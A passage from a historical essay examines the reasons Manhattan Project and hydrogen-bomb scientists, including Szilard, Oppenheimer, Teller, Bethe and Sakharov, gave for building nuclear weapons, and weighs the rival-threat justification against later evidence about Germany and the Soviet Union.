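In his account of that attempt, Szilard describes seeing the limit premise fail. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State, at Byrnes's home in South Carolina. Szilard remembered Byrnes arguing that Russia might be more manageable if American military power impressed it, and that Congress would want to know what it had bought for two billion dollars. Neither reason concerned Germany. Byrnes also passed on Groves's assurance that Russia had no uranium, a claim Szilard thought nobody could responsibly make about so large a country.

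When the magazine asked whether his views had changed since 1945, Szilard said that they had not, except that he could now put them more clearly. But he had changed his position on at least two points. The Franck Report, which he signed, had proposed a demonstration. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes a 1960 passage in which he doubted that a demonstration had been the real issue, and said that forcing an end to the war by threatening violence was in a sense "just as immoral" as using it. The 1945 petition had already asked for published surrender terms, but he now put all the blame on the demand for unconditional surrender. He called invading Japan and bombing its cities "fake alternatives", because the United States could have negotiated.

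He had also given up much of the argument for secrecy. He had told Byrnes that even testing the bomb would reveal it, and that using it might start an arms race with Russia. By 1960 he had learned that the Russians knew about the work all along, and he thought that cancelling the test would have gained little time. On the tapes he conceded that Byrnes had a point, because a government doesn't make policy on such a thing until it is under pressure.

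Yet he told *U.S. News* that the country could probably have avoided a nuclear arms race if it had not bombed Japan. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same interview, that the Russians had to hurry because they would not want the Americans to have a monopoly. The United States would have had a monopoly even if it had not dropped the bomb. His claim holds only if the United States would then have given the bomb up, and he did make that condition, saying that it could have been done "if we had really wanted" to.

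Leo Szilard imagined that Germany had made two atomic bombs first, dropped them on Rochester and Buffalo, run out of bombs and lost the war. He asked whether anyone could doubt that the Allies would have called this a war crime and hanged those responsible. He used the example to argue that governments in a crisis act from expediency and that the American government was no exception. Before the war he had believed that it was, up to a point, different from others. That belief helps to explain why, in 1939, he was willing to give it such a weapon without asking for limits on its use.

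Szilard did not say in either set of recollections that starting the work had been wrong. In *Thinking Ahead with . . . Leo Szilard*, an interview in *International Science and Technology* in May 1962, he gave reasons other than penance for moving into biology after the war. He had wanted to study biology since 1933, and he disliked the committees and large machines that physics now required. He also remarked that when somebody does something "there are usually many motivations involved".

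### Oppenheimer's several answers

J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the fullest early list of reasons in a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, soon after he resigned as director. The laboratory later published it as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (Oppenheimer, 2023). He warned that "what people say of their motives is not adequate", then put fear of the enemy first, along with an early feeling that the war might be impossible to win without atomic weapons. He said that these "wore off a little" once it became clear that the Allies would win anyway.

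Other people, he went on, had been curious or had wanted adventure. Some thought that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it while the horrors of war were fresh, the argument that had prevailed at Robert Wilson's meeting. Others thought that the United States was the country where developing the bomb was least likely to end in disaster. He believed all of these reasons were true, and thought he had given them all himself at some time.

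Oppenheimer said that the scientists had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity". In his view, a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it, and so "cannot stop such a thing".

Oppenheimer's claim that scientists cannot help finding things out is persuasive as a description of how people at Los Alamos felt, and it agrees with the reason Rotblat heard most often, which was curiosity. Oppenheimer was speaking only three months after Hiroshima, to Los Alamos colleagues who could have contradicted him. As a justification, the claim is too broad, because it would have excused a German physicist who built a bomb for Hitler. It is also false as a general rule, since Rotblat had stopped working on the bomb. The claim was useful to Oppenheimer that evening because much of his speech protested against secrecy and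 official control of science, and scientists who cannot help finding things out are hard to regulate.

He gave a different answer in July 1953, in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the arms race with the Soviet Union. He wrote that the Americans had developed the bomb "under the stimulus of the fear that the Germans might be at it". He did not mention curiosity or necessity, and he moved straight on to the deliberations over Japan and the decision to use the bomb without explaining why the work had continued after that fear was gone. One sentence in an article on another subject is not a full account of his motives, but it shows which reason he chose when he had room for only one and was writing for readers who cared about policy.

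Oppenheimer's best-known remark about the bomb belongs to neither version. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1947, he said that "the physicists have known sin". Many people have taken this as remorse for Hiroshima, but he gave a narrower explanation to CBS News in 1965. In GIPHY's *What Oppenheimer said about the atomic bomb in 1965*, a set of captioned clips from the interview, he says that the use of the bomb had revealed the "sin of pride" in him and his team, who had set out to affect the course of events in a major way. He said that nobody could think with ease about causing more than 100,000 deaths, but also that the government had reached its decision "in good faith, with regret". He was uneasy about what the work had done to the people who did it, but he did not say in any of these statements that they should have refused.

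### Discovery, friendship and radar

In July 1945, Edward Teller told Szilard that he had not worked on the bomb from duty. *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945) gives his reason as "I worked because the problems interested me" and does not mention Germany. Teller wrote that he would stop working if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but he was not convinced. He thought that no agreement could outlaw a single weapon and that the only hope was to show people that another war would be fatal, for which using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing". He also thought that scientists had made the bomb by accident of profession and should not have a voice in how it was used.

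Teller gave a very different account in a lecture in Budapest on 25 November 1993, which appeared in English as *Hiroshima* (Teller, 1999). By then he regarded the bombing as "a serious mistake". He said he would have signed Szilard's petition, but did not dare collect signatures without asking Oppenheimer, who told him angrily that technical people should stay out of politics. Months later he learned that Oppenheimer had been advising the government to use the bomb. In an interview with S. L. Sanger, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said he was "ashamed" to have let Oppenheimer talk him out of "the right intention".

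In Budapest, Teller summarised his 1945 letter as saying that he had wanted to support Szilard but had to keep to what he was expert in. In fact, he had told Szilard in the letter that he disagreed. He explained that he had expected the censors to pass the letter to Oppenheimer. This may explain why he did not mention his conversation with Oppenheimer, but it is a weaker explanation for his argument that combat use might be best. He also sent Oppenheimer a copy, with a note saying that it agreed with Oppenheimer's views on the main points. He remembered Szilard proposing to show the bomb to the Japanese, which neither version of the petition had asked for. He had reason to prefer a story in which Oppenheimer silenced him, because he had testified against Oppenheimer at the 1954 security hearing and lost many friends over it.

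The later story could still be partly true, since he may have half believed the letter even if he wrote it to please his director. But the letter is the better evidence of what he was prepared to defend in July 1945.

Teller hardly changed his mind about building the bomb. In his memoirs, published in 2001, he said he could not agree with his younger self, who had called the work terrible, because finding out what was possible had been "our job as scientists". He had changed his mind only about the bomb's use. He now thought it should have been exploded at night about 10,000 metres above Tokyo Bay, where he said ten million people would have seen it and nobody would have died. He faulted himself and his colleagues for never having worked out how to do this.

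The Austrian-born physicist Victor Weisskopf, who helped to lead the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in his memoir *The Joy of Insight* (1991) that he could no longer be certain that fear of a Nazi bomb had been his only motive. He may simply have wanted to join the important work his friends were doing, and he remembered being proud of it. He was admitting that he might have gone to Los Alamos even without the German threat, though it was true enough to give as a reason. Nothing in the record can test his doubt, but it is more believable because it does him no credit.

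Isidor Rabi, an American physicist who hated the Nazis, turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) collects his reasons. The first was that he took the war seriously and "We could lose it with insufficient radar", so he stayed at the radar laboratory in Massachusetts, where some colleagues called the bomb a "fool's project". His wife also did not want to move, and he had disliked bombing since 1933, when he saw pictures of Japanese bombs falling on a suburb of Shanghai. He still visited Los Alamos as a consultant.

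Rabi's choice to work on radar helps test the claim of those who said that the threat from Germany had left them no alternative. He felt the same threat but concluded that other work would do more against it. Lamperti thinks that hindsight has proved him right, because radar was essential to winning the war and the bomb was not. That is partly fair, but radar would have been no answer to a German atomic bomb, and Rabi could leave that danger to Los Alamos because other people had gone there.

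He did not consistently oppose bombing either. His radar work helped aircraft bomb German cities, which he said he had not minded so much "because they were Nazis". He accepted the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki because he thought they helped end the war quickly, although he knew that Japan was already defeated.

### The defenders

Arthur Compton, the director who had told Washington in July 1945 that he favoured using the bomb, kept to that position. Byers quotes his 1946 essay, *The Moral Meaning of the Atomic Bomb*, which argued that a well-dispersed air force with atomic bombs could act as a world police and prevent war. Compton thought the American monopoly would be short, so the country had to work quickly, and he described this as an obligation that came with the power "God has seen fit to give us". In his book *Atomic Quest* (1956), he recalled asking Groves whether he would put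 the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, but asked Compton to name an agency that could do more for it than the United States.

Compton had feared a German bomb as much as anyone in 1942, but he later defended the work as a way to keep nuclear weapons from totalitarian governments in general. This argument extended beyond Germany and made the work a lasting duty, not just a response to a wartime emergency. Oppenheimer had listed a milder form of the same argument in November 1945.

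Compton's argument has some merit. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, as some other governments might have done. Compton was also right that the monopoly would be brief. But he gave no reason why other nations would accept an American police force armed with atomic bombs, and no such force was created. Byers contrasts him with Franck's group and suggests that Americans like him may have trusted their government more naively than Europeans did. She sympathises with Franck and Szilard, and her explanation is a guess about temperament that does not answer Compton's argument.

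His brother Karl Compton, a physicist and president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had sat on the Interim Committee. In *If the Atomic Bomb Had Not Been Used* (*Atlantic Monthly*, December 1946), he defended the bomb's use on different grounds. He believed it had saved hundreds of thousands, perhaps several million, American and Japanese lives, because the war would otherwise have gone on for many months.

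The main evidence against Karl Compton appeared in the same year. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the effects of air attack, concluded that even without the atomic bombs Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, the planned date of the invasion. Like Compton's argument, this was a judgement about events that never happened, and people who believed in conventional bombing had reason to welcome it. Even if the Survey was right, part of Compton's argument still holds, because if Japan had held out until the end of December, another four and a half months of blockade, air raids and fighting in Asia would have killed a great many people. But the estimates in the millions depend on an invasion that the Survey considered unnecessary.

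Before Hiroshima, few chemists at the Met Lab signed Szilard's first petition. When he asked why, they told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than fighting on without it. This disturbed Szilard. He remembered Germans in the early 1930s asking what good it would do to oppose the Nazis, since they would only lose their influence, and he thought this habit of weighing consequences had allowed Hitler to take power.

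The comparison is unfair to the chemists, who were weighing other people's lives and not their own careers. Szilard's appeals to the government were also mostly about consequences. The comparison applies better to scientists who said that their protest would have changed nothing, as Teller did in Budapest. A scientist who says he joined because his contribution could make a difference, but stayed silent because it couldn't, should explain what changed.

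*Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a newspaper article from August 1963, reports that Groves, then 66, still thought the decision to use the bomb was right, while Szilard, 65, still thought it was wrong.

### Where the statements fall

| Speaker | Date and audience | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | November 1945, Los Alamos scientists | Another reason: "organic necessity" |
| Oppenheimer | July 1953, *Bulletin* readers | The German threat, with no reason given for continuing |
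| Einstein | 1947, *Newsweek* | Regret, because the threat proved false |
| Einstein | 1954, Linus Pauling | Regret, with the German danger as an excuse |
| Szilard | About 1960, visitors with a tape recorder | The threat justified starting but not continuing |
| Teller | July 1945, Szilard | Another reason: interest in the problems |
| Teller | November 1993, lecture audience in Budapest | Use was a mistake; no regret about building |
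| Weisskopf | 1991, readers of his memoir | The German threat, mixed with friendship and pride |
| Rabi | Later recollections | Chose radar; accepted use as ending the war quickly |
| Arthur Compton | 1946 and 1956, general readers | Another reason: peace through American power |
| Karl Compton | December 1946, magazine readers | Another reason: saving lives |

Nobody in the table argued that the German threat had justified the work all the way to August 1945. Oppenheimer's 1953 sentence comes closest, but only because he left out the argument. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test, so anyone who defended the whole project needed a second reason for its last part. The rival-threat justification appears in these statements mainly as an explanation of why people began the work.

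### How far to trust the later accounts

Everyone who spoke after August 1945 knew that Germany had built no bomb and that American bombs had destroyed two cities. Einstein's remark to *Newsweek* depends on that knowledge. Hindsight also changes which of several true reasons a person gives first. A scientist in 1942 could have acted from fear of Germany, curiosity and ambition all at once, as Weisskopf suspected, and if he later wants others to think well of him, he will mention fear first.

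Scientists also misremembered small details that can be checked against documents. Szilard recalled about 53 signatures on his first petition, which had 59. He dated the second petition to the day before the first bomb test, but the signed copies are dated the day after. He said that James Franck was willing to sign if the petition went through official channels, and that he himself had agreed to this, but Franck's name is not among the 70 signatures. These errors don't affect his reasons for opposing the bomb's use, but he was equally confident about conversations that nobody can check, including the one with Byrnes. In 1982 Wilson described the Los Alamos meeting on whether to stop, but about twelve years earlier he had written that neither he nor, to his knowledge, any friend raised the question when Germany fell. Both accounts can be true if the meeting came before the surrender.

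Secrecy kept some reasons and facts from the public and from the scientists themselves. In *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer, 1946), Oppenheimer told his listeners that he would have liked to share the scientists' pride in the physics behind the bomb, but that on the President's instructions the story was too dangerous to tell. Until 1960 Szilard could not show anyone the Army's letter explaining why his petition had to stay secret. Scientists who gave their reasons in the 1940s therefore often did so without documents that would have supported or embarrassed them.

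However, memoirs sometimes preserve things that nobody wrote down at the time. Samuel Goudsmit of the Alsos Mission recalled telling an Army major early in 1945 how wonderful it was that the Germans had no atomic bomb, since the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied that the United States would use such a weapon if it had one. The story is easier to believe because it makes Goudsmit look foolishly naive, and because the major's forecast matches what Groves and others wrote in papers that the government released later.

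Szilard and Teller also revised their view of the German physicists. In 1962 *Thinking Ahead with . . . Leo Szilard* recorded Szilard's belief that they had a "subconscious impediment" to giving Hitler a bomb. His evidence was that they had tested graphite as a reactor material only once, got a wrong answer, and dropped it. Teller cited the same experiment when he told his Budapest audience he was sure that Heisenberg, his old professor, had sabotaged the work, though he admitted his opinion might be subjective. Popp and colleagues have since found a simpler explanation for the German failure, which is that the physicists understood little about bombs.

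If Szilard and Teller were right, the men they had feared most in 1939 were among the least likely to arm Hitler. Neither thought this made their original fear less justified. They could not have known Heisenberg's intentions in 1939, and they came to a charitable view of them long after it could have changed what they did.

The largest gap in this evidence is that the table covers only eight famous men, while the Manhattan Project employed thousands of scientists. Hundreds of veterans later recorded interviews, but no known study has sorted the interviews by the reasons people gave, so the share of scientists in each of the four groups is unknown. Some lesser-known scientists, such as Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, also wrote memoirs, but they too were people who wanted to write about the project.

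The accounts of famous scientists could mislead readers about how common regret was. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists, suppose 100 regretted building the bomb, and journalists interviewed half of them but only a tenth of the other 900, because regret makes a better story. Of the 140 published interviews, 50 would be with regretful scientists, so a reader might conclude that about 36% of the group were sorry, when the true figure was 10%. If scientists who felt guilty refused to talk, the interviews could instead understate regret.

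## Decisions after the war: the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet rival

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Within weeks American scientists were arguing about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, before the Soviet Union did. Many of them had worked on the atomic bomb and now had to judge again whether the threat from a rival justified building a weapon. This time the rival undoubtedly had a nuclear programme. The argument also began before anyone knew how to make the weapon, whereas hardly anyone had questioned the wartime work before Germany's defeat.

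### A forecast four years out

Houghton finds that American intelligence officers, scientists, generals and politicians broadly agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union took half the time they had predicted. Yet many of the same people, working in the same intelligence effort, had correctly concluded in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

Houghton's explanation is mainly about organisation. From 1943 Groves controlled all atomic intelligence, so a single office gathered the information, interpreted it and could persuade the country's leaders of its conclusions. After the war the government dismantled much of this system and rebuilt it slowly, because its leaders thought they had years, perhaps decades, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Several agencies collected scraps of information, and analysts filled the gaps by extrapolating from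 the American and German projects. Because their estimates were reassuring, nobody saw a reason to improve the system.

Houghton rejects the common view that Soviet secrecy alone explains why American intelligence misjudged the Soviet Union. But no reorganisation could have given the successors of Groves's men the same access to a rival's papers. Goudsmit could read the Strasbourg papers because Allied soldiers had captured the city, and the Americans had no prospect of capturing Moscow. In 1942, without such access, American scientists had wrongly believed that Germany was ahead. In both cases the Americans had little evidence and relied on their general opinion of the rival. The scientists admired German physics and expected too much of it, while Groves believed that Russia had no uranium. American intelligence had correctly dismissed Japan for similar reasons, including its lack of raw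 materials and industry.

Some scientists had made better forecasts. Hans Bethe, a German-born physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated with a colleague in 1945 that a determined nation would need about five years to build a bomb. The Franck committee had said three or four. Los Alamos nevertheless planned on a Soviet bomb in 1952. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes an October 1949 letter from the laboratory's associate director, John Manley, to the staff. He wrote that because they knew almost nothing of Soviet efforts, they should stop assuming any timetable and work as fast as their resources allowed. Frisch and Peierls had drawn a similar conclusion from ignorance in 1940. In October the Americans knew that the Soviet bomb had worked, but otherwise little more than they had known in the summer, when their lack of information had not alarmed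 them.

### Scientists who changed sides

A hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse nuclei of heavy hydrogen. Heavy hydrogen is cheap, so a designer can keep adding it to make larger explosions. But the designs of 1949 also needed tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. Reactors that made tritium could not use the same neutrons to make plutonium, so for each hydrogen bomb it built, the country could build fewer atomic bombs.

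Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading scientists changed their minds about the weapon at least once.

| Scientist | To June 1945 | September 1945 | 1947 to August 1949 | October 1949 to January 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | For, uneasily | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviet Union also refrained |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For |
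| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid little attention | For |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

In September 1945 Compton wrote that he and the rest of the scientific panel would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with the hydrogen bomb. Teller disagreed. A month later he told Fermi that if the bomb was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it, and that international control would be more stable if people knew how dangerous the bomb was. After talks on international control failed in 1946, Fermi and Compton again supported the work. They seem to have changed their minds because of relations with the Soviet Union rather than technical progress, since nobody had yet found a design that worked.

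### The General Advisory Committee refuses

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the Manhattan Project, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in late October 1949, with Oppenheimer in the chair. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written that he deplored the idea but could not conclude that the country should refuse.

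In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted more uranium and plutonium, and atomic weapons for use on the battlefield. It thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But all eight members hoped the country could avoid developing it, and agreed that committing to an all-out effort then would be wrong.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that its destructive power had no inherent limit, that it would kill vast numbers of civilians and "might become a weapon of genocide", and that having it would turn world opinion against the United States. They also disputed the remedy premise, without claiming that the Soviet Union would hold back. They thought that American work on the bomb would not deter Soviet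 work, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reply. They saw renunciation as a chance of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war".

Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to renounce it only if others did. They proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop it. A country would have to test such a bomb before it could rely on it, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, so the pledge would work without inspectors. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

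Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist who had lunch with Oppenheimer during the meeting, later recalled him saying that the Soviet Union would not build the bomb if the United States did not. The six members' written case was more careful, because it did not depend on other countries following the American example. Galison and Bernstein find a gap in both the six members' position and that of Fermi and Rabi. If atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, Fermi and Rabi did not explain why the United States should build its own once the Soviet Union did. The members also did not explain why they had supported slow research on the weapon since 1947.

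Conant seems to have persuaded the others to oppose the hydrogen bomb. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to him that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later Oppenheimer signed a statement that it should never be produced. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, a lawyer asked whether the statement had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program", according to Time's *National Affairs*.

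Another member, the physicist Lee DuBridge, calculated in December how much the weapon would add. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. He thought about thirty atomic bombs could do the same damage to any realistic target. Each hydrogen bomb would use reactor time and material that could make eight atomic bombs. After including other costs, he estimated that it would destroy a given area only two or three times more cheaply. He thought it was useful only for annihilating large cities.

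### The case for going ahead

Teller wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos on 13 October that Soviet progress was at least comparable to American progress. He warned that if the Russians demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first, "our situation will be hopeless". Three days earlier, Ernest Lawrence and Alvarez had told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They argued that the leading Soviet physicist Peter Kapitsa was an authority on light elements, and that a country unable to match American production of atomic bombs had every incentive to try to build a more powerful one.

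The point about incentives was reasonable, but Kapitsa was as poor a guide to the Soviet programme as Heisenberg had been to the German one. He had quarrelled with Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief and the head of the Soviet atomic project, and had left the project by the end of 1945. By 1949 he had lost his institute and was doing experiments at his country house.

Lewis Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy Commissioners, made the fullest case for the hydrogen bomb. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States should not give up any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. He thought the bomb might take about two years to develop, so a Russian project begun some years earlier "may be well along to completion". He did not expect "a government of atheists" to refrain on moral grounds. He also doubted that the Kremlin would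 believe an American promise to refrain, and thought that breaking the promise in a crisis might look like hostile intent. He quoted the scientific panel's June 1945 recommendation of research on the bomb, which Oppenheimer and Fermi had supported.

Strauss had no information about Soviet progress. His argument about broken promises is stronger, because it would apply even if Soviet leaders were merely cautious. It counts more against the unconditional promise that six of the advisers wanted than against the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, because under that pledge a Soviet test would have given the United States an obvious reason to start work.

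Strauss put three written questions to his fellow commissioner Henry Smyth, the author of the official history of the bomb project. He asked whether the Soviet Union could probably make a hydrogen bomb and whether it might try. Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could afford not to have the weapon. Smyth wrote "I don't know", and asked whether the country could afford the international situation for which it was partly responsible. Both men accepted that the Soviet Union might build the bomb, but they disagreed about whether building an American one would reduce the threat or increase it.

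McMahon told Truman that one hydrogen bomb might scorch 1,000 square miles, that 143 atomic bombs could destroy the same area, and that he saw no moral difference between the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and the United States did not.

### Truman's decision

Truman asked three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed the weapon. Acheson had heard Oppenheimer's case and, according to an associate, asked how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 the three recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal was reluctant. Truman approved this the same day in a seven-minute meeting.

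In his 1950 *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library), Truman said that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy. This was a version of the limit premise, but governments never agreed on such a plan. In a poll from around the same time, 73% of Americans supported the bomb and 18% opposed it, though about half would have preferred seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

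Some scientists who had worked against Germany would not work against the Soviet Union. Mather (1950), in *Prof. Kirtley F. mather, February 19, 1950*, said that people who had overcome grave doubts because of Germany no longer felt obliged to do so, and that the Commission was struggling to recruit. In a memoir published by the National Security Archive, a young physicist who joined the hydrogen bomb project counted only three senior scientists, including Teller, who came to work on it full time. But when Bethe defended the advisers' position at Los Alamos around April 1950, he met "almost universal hostility".

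### Hans Bethe refuses and returns

Bethe had joined the Manhattan Project out of fear of a German bomb. In October 1949 he seriously considered Teller's invitation to return to Los Alamos full time. He turned Teller down after a long talk with Victor Weisskopf, in which they agreed that even if the United States won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, the world afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve.

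In February 1950 Bethe and eleven other physicists called on the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. Bethe (1950) then gave his reasons in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argued that Americans objected to Soviet methods more than to Soviet aims, and would betray their cause if they adopted mass slaughter as a method. He also denied that the Soviet Union would gain much by having the weapon first. Harold Urey had warned that the Russians might then demand surrender, but Bethe replied that they could not destroy all the American atomic bombs and aircraft at once, so the United States could still retaliate. He concluded that the only valid reason for building hydrogen bombs was to prevent the Russians from using theirs. He also warned that American decisions influenced Soviet ones, since Moscow had learned from Truman's announcement that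 the Americans thought the weapon feasible.

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, and Bethe started thermonuclear work that summer. But in 1954, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said he had mainly hoped to prove that the weapon could not be made, which would have given the United States the greatest security. He was testifying for Oppenheimer, whose accusers treated doubts about the bomb as evidence of disloyalty. Admitting that he had hoped the project would fail could only have hurt him with them, which makes his account more believable, though Korea may also have influenced him.

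His hope was reasonable in 1950. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had just found that Teller's original design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, and work by Ulam and Fermi that summer revealed more problems. But these results did not show that every design must fail, which would have been much harder to prove. A secret American proof would also have reassured only the Americans unless Soviet physicists reached the same result. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a new design, which Bethe thought as surprising as the discovery of fission. Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, suggests that Teller's despair over the failed design had stimulated the invention. If so, the sceptics contributed to the new design by showing that the original would not work.

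Bethe then worked on the new design because he thought that if anyone could have such a bomb, the United States should have it first. Los Alamos tested it successfully on 1 November 1952. In the 1954 article he called the development of the hydrogen bomb "a calamity", but argued that anyone already in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it". On this view, a scientist can object before a race starts but must help win it once it has. He never explained why his arguments of April 1950 no longer applied. If atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, they were still enough after 1951. In the same article he argued that the United States would have been in quite a good position in 1954 even if only the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs.

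Bethe gave yet another reason in 1968. Garwin and von Hippel (2005), in *In Memoriam*, quote him as saying that "if I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would", and that by being at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. The first reason conflicts with the contribution premise, and the second relies on a version of it. He could consistently hold both if he thought he had more influence on policy than on physics. He did advise President Eisenhower on a nuclear test ban. But he added: "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist." In 1983, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*, he said that the hydrogen bomb was unnecessary and "should not have been done".

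In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe's *Letter from Nobel Laureate* called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from creating, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (1995) forwarded the letter to Pugwash, an international conference of scientists concerned with arms control. American Scientist calls the appeal perhaps inconsistent with Bethe's earlier work, but the Cold War had ended by then and no rival was racing the United States. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*, that adventurous nations made complete disarmament impossible, but that 50 weapons would be enough instead of 20,000.

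### The Soviet scientists' reasons

Soviet physicists gave much the same justification, with the United States as the rival. Yuli Khariton, who directed the laboratory that designed the Soviet bombs, recalled in the early 1990s that his government had regarded Hiroshima as atomic blackmail and a threat of a new and worse war. For these scientists the threat was plainly real, because the Americans had the bomb and had used it. They were also less free than their American colleagues to refuse the work. When Khariton gave this account, the Soviet Union had collapsed and he no longer had to defend its policy, but he was still defending his life's work.

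Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, explained his reasons in his memoirs, published in 1990. He had turned down two invitations to do nuclear work before the authorities assigned him to a hydrogen bomb group in 1948 without asking him. But he wrote that nobody had forced him to work as hard as he did. He found the physics fascinating, as Teller had. He also thought of himself as a soldier in a scientific war, and believed the work was essential to restore a balance of power and so prevent war.

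Sakharov never stopped believing that this balance had been needed. In a 1988 speech he called the work on both sides a tragedy and said that nobody would ever know whether it had really helped to keep the peace, but that he and his colleagues had been convinced of it at the time. He did stop trusting the men who controlled the weapon to use it only for that purpose. After a successful test in November 1955, he proposed a toast to the hope that such bombs would explode only over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge replied with a coarse joke, which Sakharov understood to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave others to decide how to use them. In 1961 Khrushchev publicly rebuked him for opposing new tests. He later lost his secret work because of a 1968 essay on coexistence with the West, which circulated abroad.

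Sakharov also disagreed with the American scientists who had wanted their country to hold back. In his memoirs he argued that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. He thought Teller had judged Soviet leaders more accurately than Oppenheimer. Sakharov knew the weapons programme from the inside and had no wish to flatter the Soviet government, so his view deserves weight. But in 1950 he was a junior scientist without access to Stalin, and he was describing how a government would have responded to an offer it never received.

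### A rival that reacts

Soviet records that became public in the 1990s show that Strauss was right that the Soviet programme was under way before Truman's announcement. Soviet physicists had begun studying the hydrogen bomb by 1946, and Sakharov's group started work in 1948, after Klaus Fuchs had passed on information about the American design. But the government did not order the weapon built until 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman spoke. This fits Bethe's warning that the announcement would speed up any work the Russians had already begun, though they might have given the order that year anyway.

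Fuchs could not have handed over a workable hydrogen bomb design, because the Americans did not have one when he left Los Alamos in 1946. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) disputed that the Russians could have developed a usable weapon from what Fuchs had told them. His information did, however, show them that the Americans were taking the weapon seriously.

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion. Bethe, who had chaired the American committee that analysed the test, insisted that it was not a true hydrogen bomb. He dated the first true Soviet one to late 1955, three years after the United States tested its own. The fear that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb was therefore reasonable and correct, but the fear that it was ahead in 1949 was mistaken.

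If the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 before deciding to build a hydrogen bomb, it would have had one in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. This estimate assumes that the project would still have taken 33 months, the time from Truman's decision to the test of November 1952. It also assumes that the Americans would have found the new design just as quickly, and that the Soviet Union would have moved at the same pace without an American test. In the meantime, the United States would have relied on atomic bombs, the largest of which had half the power of the Soviet weapon of 1953, according to figures that Bethe used but could not confirm. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the government's second weapons laboratory, judged that the advisers who opposed the bomb in 1949 had been basically correct.

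The hydrogen bomb therefore tests the rival-threat justification in a way that the German bomb could not. Hitler ordered no major effort in response to the Manhattan Project, so the American work did nothing to make the German threat real. With the Soviet Union, each side's work gave the other's scientists a good reason to continue. Building a weapon because a rival is expected to build one may lead the rival to build it, or to build it sooner. When that happens, the rival's weapon is weaker evidence that building first was necessary.

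## Biological weapons in the Second World War

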